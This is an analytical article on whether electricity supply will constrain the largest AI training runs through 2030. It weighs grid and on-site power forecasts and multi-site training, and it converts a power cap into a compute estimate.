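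It is unclear from the public record whether anyone has done this. Grok 4 still has the highest compute estimate in *Power & grid demand*, a web page that reproduces Epoch AI's data on models. The page also lists a later model, Composer 2.5 from the coding company Cursor, at about 4×10^25 FLOP, less than a tenth of Grok 4's total. Models are released some time after they are trained, so those trained on the capacity that opened in the second half of 2026 may not appear until well into 2027.

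The largest sites will have much less power to spare by 2028. The forecast for one run at the start of that year is 0.9–2.0 GW. Epoch AI expects Colossus 2 to reach 1,531 MW of IT power in early 2027, or about 2.1 GW of facility power, and Hyperion to open with about 2 GW. A run at the bottom of the range would use about 40% of Colossus 2's facility power, and a run at the top would use nearly all of it.

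The sites due in 2028 have about half the power that the 2.3x trend predicts. The largest, Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin, is due to have 2,263 MW of IT power, or about 2.7 GW in total, in May 2028. Epoch AI fitted a separate line to the five future records and found slower growth of 1.5x a year. At that rate, the largest site would have about 5 GW at the start of 2030, enough for a 4 GW run but far short of 16 GW.

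Epoch AI regards this as weak evidence of a slowdown, because construction schedules change and there are only five data points. Its projections have also shifted quickly. In June 2026, Epoch AI expected the record for computing capacity to return to its trend by early 2028, partly because of a site in Cedar Rapids, Iowa. The September analysis does not list that site among the future power records.

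## Whether power will limit training, and how to put that limit into a forecast

If the largest sites do grow more slowly over the next few years, a shortage of power could be the reason. *Scaling Intelligence* can't settle this, because EPRI forecasts only how much power developers would need if they kept scaling and does not model how much they could get.

Reading the range as a prediction of what developers will build can lead to mistakes. A utility might plan transmission lines and power plants for a 16 GW load that no developer can assemble. Someone forecasting AI progress might treat compute growth of 4.2x a year as a finding, when EPRI assumed it. If the largest training run of 2030 draws only 3 GW, the demand forecast could still be right, because developers may have wanted more power than they could get.

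We can learn little about the limit from past training runs because they were too small to reach it. GPT-4 needed 22 MW when large data centers could already draw hundreds. EPRI thinks that finding more than a few gigawatts at one site may be extremely difficult, and that 10 GW runs may not be feasible by 2030 even if developers spread them over several sites.

### The 2024 estimate of supply

In *Can AI scaling continue through 2030*, a 2024 study that EPRI cites, Epoch AI estimated the power supply and examined whether training compute could keep growing 4x a year to 2030. That would take a training run of 2×10^29 FLOP, about 5,000 times the compute used to train Llama 3.1 405B. Epoch AI expected more efficient chips to cut the power needed by a factor of four, 8-bit numbers by two and longer runs by three, or 24 in all. The power needed would then grow only about 200-fold, from 27 MW to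 6 GW.

Epoch AI thought a single site could probably get 1–5 GW. The low end matched a contract Amazon had signed for up to 960 MW from a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, and the high end matched press reports of OpenAI's plans. Northern Virginia, the largest data center hub in the country, had 5 GW of capacity across nearly 300 data centers and seemed likely to reach 10 GW by 2030. Epoch AI therefore doubted that any local supply could support a training run above 10 GW.

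The estimate for a network of sites starts from total US data center capacity, which was about 40 GW and would reach 90 GW by 2030 at 15% growth a year. Ordinary computing would take 60 GW, leaving 30 GW for AI. If the largest company held a third of that and devoted 80% of its share to one run, the run could draw 8 GW. Because each step is uncertain, the estimate ranges from 2 to 45 GW.

| Location of the run | Power available by 2030 | Largest possible run |
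|---|---|---|
| One site | 1–5 GW | 1×10^28 to 3×10^29 FLOP |
| Several US sites | 2–45 GW | 2×10^28 to 2×10^30 FLOP |

Epoch AI concluded that a run of 2×10^29 FLOP would probably be feasible, and that power would become the limit before chips did.

The national part of this estimate now looks too low. Epoch AI put worldwide AI capacity at about 30 GW in the last quarter of 2025. If half of that was in the United States, the country was halfway to the 2030 figure with four years left. The range for a single site looks more accurate. A few sites have passed 1 GW, and the largest due by mid-2028 will have less than 3 GW.

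### Waiting for the grid

Time is the main obstacle. In the United States, grid connection requests for 200 MW or more take over 55 months to process, according to Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* (October 2025). At 55 months, a request filed in December 2026 would be processed in July 2031. In Northern Virginia, the wait for power can reach seven years, according to *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. New transmission lines typically take about 10 years.

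The equipment is also scarce. The International Energy Agency (IEA) reports in *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* that supplies of gas turbines, transformers and advanced chips have tightened over the past year, and that the agencies that approve data centers are struggling with the number of proposals. Latitude Media's *2026 trends* describes a massive backlog of turbine orders and rising capital costs.

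Worldwide, more than 2,500 GW of projects are waiting for a grid connection, according to IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030*. Most of that capacity can't be for data centers, since it is many times their total demand, and the queue includes solar farms, wind farms and batteries.

The IEA still forecasts growth despite these bottlenecks. Its *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* projects that data centers of all kinds will use 950 TWh in 2030, up from 485 TWh in 2025. Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026) reports that the IEA warned again in its November 2026 annual outlook that demand could double by 2030 and strain grids. The IEA expects the electricity use of AI-focused data centers to triple, or grow about 25% a year, while the white paper's chip-based projections have AI power growing by more than 60%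 a year.

Opposition can add to the delays. Two utilities challenged Amazon's nuclear contract, arguing that it let the company avoid its share of grid costs, and tried to cap it at 300 MW. Residents have grievances too. Ostrovsky reports that nitrogen dioxide levels rose sharply near Colossus in Memphis after xAI installed gas turbines. An independent market monitor found that data centers accounted for up to a quarter of a 76% rise in wholesale electricity prices in mid-Atlantic and Midwestern states in early 2026.

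### Generating power on site

Developers who can't wait for a grid connection are building their own power plants. xAI used gas turbines to bring a 140 MW data center online in 122 days. *US Grid Constraints* (2026), by Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues at the chip and data center research firm SemiAnalysis, predicts that on-site power will serve more than half of the data centers added each year by 2028.

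On-site power plants have grown quickly. In October 2025, Epoch AI knew of no planned AI data center that would generate more than 1 GW off the grid. SemiAnalysis has since described an OpenAI campus in Shackelford County, Texas, with 1.4 GW of IT power and more than 500 gas engines of 4.25 MW each, which together can produce over 2.1 GW. With the usual allowance for cooling and other overhead, the campus needs 1.7–2.0 GW, leaving only a modest reserve for breakdowns.

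Epoch AI notes that generating gigawatts of gas power at a site like this requires a large pipeline, and the head of NextEra, the largest US utility, has named pipeline construction as a possible obstacle. The national pace of building gas plants is less of a concern, since the United States added a net 25 GW of them a year between 2000 and 2010.

### Cheap power, slow grids and inflated forecasts

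The argument that developers will find the power is that it costs little compared with the chips. In the 2024 study, Epoch AI estimated that building enough gas power capacity for one H100, which sold for about $30,000, would cost $1,500–4,000, and running that capacity would cost about $2,000. Together, these would add at most around 20% to the price of the chip. Computing power per dollar is rising faster than computing power per watt, so a dollar's worth of chips will need more power in the future. Epoch AI estimated that by 2030 power would cost 40% as much as the chips, which developers could still afford.

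Ostrovsky also thinks the United States will probably build enough. US generation has barely grown in decades, but neither has demand, so the slow record is weak evidence about what utilities could do for customers willing to pay. Other Epoch AI researchers made a similar case in December 2025, in an essay titled *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?*

CSIS agrees that developers will pay almost any price for power, but concludes that power will still limit training. Paying more doesn't get a transmission line built in two years, and CSIS reports that the large cloud companies can't get enough electricity even for the chips they already own. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has also said that Meta would probably build bigger clusters if it could get the energy.

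So far the optimists have been closer to right about total AI capacity, which has grown faster than EPRI projected despite the queues. Their case is weaker for a single huge run. xAI built a data center in 122 days, but a 5 GW run would need 36 times that data center's power, and that much capacity might not be built as quickly.

A third group doubts that demand for power will grow as much as forecast. The energy analyst Amory Lovins (2025) warns that speculation about AI could lead to an overbuild costing hundreds of billions of dollars. He recalls that in 1999 the US coal industry forecast that computing would use half of the country's power by 2020, which proved far too high. Lovins also argues that AI's technical efficiency quadruples roughly every year. That rate is close to the combined gain from better chips and better algorithms, but developers have so far used such gains to build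 larger models.

Requests for power are a poor measure of demand because a developer can approach several utilities about one project, and each may count it. Latitude Media notes a surge in requests in Texas and a growing gap between grid operators' forecasts and those of transmission companies. Some observers blame the price rises in the mid-Atlantic and Midwest on a flawed forecast by the regional grid operator. Texas relies less on forecasts in its pricing, and its prices rose much less.

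Power requests can be inflated while grid connections are still slow, because speculative projects lengthen the queue for everyone. A real data center can wait years behind projects that nobody will build. If utilities got better at screening out speculative projects, the power supply for real data centers could improve without new power plants.

### Training across several sites

A developer who can't get enough power in one place can split a training run across several sites. The simplest method is data parallelism, in which each site holds a copy of the model, processes part of every batch of training data and calculates how the model should change. The sites then combine their results, update their copies and start on the next batch.

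Developers already split training across data centers that are moderate distances apart. Google has reportedly built training clusters whose data centers are 15 to 50 miles apart, and Nvidia tested the method on a 340-billion-parameter model with two data centers 1,000 km apart.

Epoch AI designed a much larger example to test whether communication between sites would take too long. The example draws 10 GW from 23 sites beside existing gas plants in the eastern United States, each with 300–800 MW to spare, and connects them with 4,800 km of optical fiber. The model has 72 trillion parameters and trains on 2,000 trillion tokens (fragments of text or other data), in batches of 1.1 billion. Training therefore takes about 1.8 million updates, and to finish in 100 days, each update can take no more than 4.8 seconds on average.

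Epoch AI allowed 250 milliseconds per update for communication. Light takes 24 milliseconds to cover the network through the fiber. Most of the remaining time goes to transmitting the data, and with links of 6 petabits per second the whole exchange takes about 220 milliseconds. Each link would have 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a major transatlantic cable. Even so, the network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the $90 billion for the data centers, which excludes about $150 billion for chips. If the sites did no computing while they communicated, the run would take about five days longer.

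This is good evidence that distance alone doesn't prevent a very large run. The power supply in the example is less convincing. One of the plants, in Maryland, has about 800 MW to spare because it runs almost only when local demand peaks, and the grid needs its power then. Epoch AI concedes that these particular plants probably won't have that much capacity available for data centers.

Splitting a run across sites also adds points of failure and requires permits in many places. Epoch AI therefore expects companies to secure the largest sites they can first, and to prefer networks for runs above 10 GW. The choice between a single site and a network strongly affects a forecast, because the supply limit for a single site is a few gigawatts, while the limit for a network depends on how much of the national total one company can control.

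### Cutting demand at peak hours

Utilities build grids for the few hours a year when demand is highest, which leaves capacity idle the rest of the time. A study by Norris and colleagues (2025), which Epoch AI cites, found that the existing US grid could supply 76 GW of new data centers if those centers agreed to cut their power use for about 22 hours a year. That is more than the 45 GW that EPRI's headline forecast adds for AI between 2025 and 2030.

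Twenty-two hours is 0.25% of a year, and even if all of them fell within a 200-day training run, it would finish less than a day late. Ostrovsky points out that if this were easy, data centers would already be doing it. Data centers would need to reduce a huge load quickly and reliably, and EPRI's DCFlex project is testing this at a smaller scale.

The 76 GW is also spread across the country, so it helps a developer who wants many medium-sized sites much more than one who wants 10 GW in one place, where the local lines would still be too small. Even the highest-capacity US transmission corridors carry only 6–7 GW over long distances. But the IEA estimates that more flexible connection rules and better grid technology could allow up to 1,600 GW of the 2,500 GW of projects in connection queues to connect in the near term.

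### Converting a power limit into a compute limit

To use power in a forecast of AI progress, project demand and supply for the same year and take the lower of the two. Then convert that power back into compute by scaling up from a known training run:

compute = C × (P / P₀) × (D / D₀) × e^n

C, P₀ and D₀ are the compute, power and duration of the known run, and P and D are the power and duration of the future run. The yearly multiplier for hardware efficiency is e, and n is the number of years between the two runs.

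Grok 3 makes a convenient starting point, with 4×10^26 FLOP, 150 MW and about 120 days. Suppose that a run at the start of 2030 can get at most 5 GW, lasts 200 days and uses hardware that has become 33% more efficient each year. It has 33 times the power, 1.67 times the duration and 4.16 times the efficiency, so

4×10^26 × 33.3 × 1.67 × 4.16 ≈ 9×10^28 FLOP

or roughly 1×10^29. On the trend of 4.2x a year, compute would instead reach 5×10^29 FLOP, which would take about 28 GW under the same assumptions. Demand is far above supply, so the 5 GW limit decides the result.

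The limit cuts compute by a factor of almost six, but this puts the capped run only about 14 months behind the trend, which reaches 9×10^28 FLOP in October 2028. Under the limit, compute still grows 3x a year on average. The next table repeats the calculation for other limits, and for EPRI's higher efficiency rate of 52%.

| Power limit in 2030 | Compute at 33% a year | Behind trend | Compute at 52% a year | Behind trend |
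|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 GW | 3.7×10^28 | 22 months | 7.2×10^28 | 17 months |
| 5 GW | 9.2×10^28 | 14 months | 1.8×10^29 | 9 months |
| 10 GW | 1.8×10^29 | 9 months | 3.6×10^29 | 3 months |
| 16 GW | 3.0×10^29 | 5 months | 5.8×10^29 | none |

Doubling the power supply would allow about six more months of growth on the trend. A twofold error in the supply estimate therefore matters less to a forecast of AI progress than to a utility.

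The 33% column is probably too low. In Epoch AI's 23-site example, a 10 GW training run lasting 100 days performs 5×10^28 FLOP with hardware available in 2025. A 5 GW run lasting 200 days would use the same energy and reach the same total. Four years of 33% annual gains would raise that total to 1.6×10^29 FLOP, close to the figure in the 52% column.

Supply is so uncertain that using a single number for it can be misleading. Suppose demand is 10 GW and supply is equally likely to be 5 or 15 GW. The training run would use 5 GW in the first case and 10 GW in the second, an average of 7.5 GW. A forecast that used only the average supply of 10 GW would miss this limit, because average supply equals demand. A simulation like EPRI's should therefore sample supply as well as demand each time, and take the lower of the two.

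### From compute to AI progress

Epoch AI said its 2×10^29 FLOP run would improve on GPT-4 as much as GPT-4 improved on GPT-2, a 2019 model that could produce only rudimentary text. That run would use 10,000 times as much compute as GPT-4, while the run limited to 5 GW would use about 4,600 times as much. Models tend to improve by a similar amount each time compute is multiplied by the same factor, and by that measure the limited run would achieve 92% of the improvement.

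Better algorithms soften the effect further. If they keep cutting the compute needed for a given result by 3x a year, the limit reduces growth in effective compute (actual compute multiplied by the gains from algorithms) from about 12.6x a year to 8.9x. This assumes researchers can still run the experiments that improve algorithms. They could run these at other sites if the limit applied only to the size of one site, but a national shortage of power could slow progress in algorithms too.

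Compute could also grow faster than the trend. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get* found that a US national project pooling the country's AI resources could carry out a training run of about 3×10^29 FLOP by the end of 2027, instead of the end of the decade. For some time, getting enough power for a run of that size would be a smaller problem than getting enough chips.

### Chips and money

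Chips could be the tighter limit even without a national project. In 2024, Epoch AI expected enough chip production by 2030 for a training run of 9×10^29 FLOP, with a range of 1×10^29 to 5×10^30. The main constraints were advanced packaging, which joins processors to memory, and memory production. But that estimate assumes one developer could get 10–40% of the world's AI chips. If a developer's share instead stayed constant, its compute could grow only as fast as total chip sales, now 2.5x a year. Starting from Grok 3, that growth would allow a run of 4×10^28 FLOP in 2030, which would need only about 2 GW.

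Money could also limit training at a similar scale. Asterisk's *Can We Build a Five Gigawatt Data Center?* puts the cost of such a site at about $150 billion, two-thirds of it for chips. That is 40% of what the large cloud companies invested in total in 2025. At the same cost per gigawatt, a 16 GW cluster would cost $480 billion, and the 28 GW needed to stay on trend in the worked example would cost about $850 billion. EPRI points out that training across several sites doesn't help with cost, because the developer has to buy the same chips wherever it puts them.
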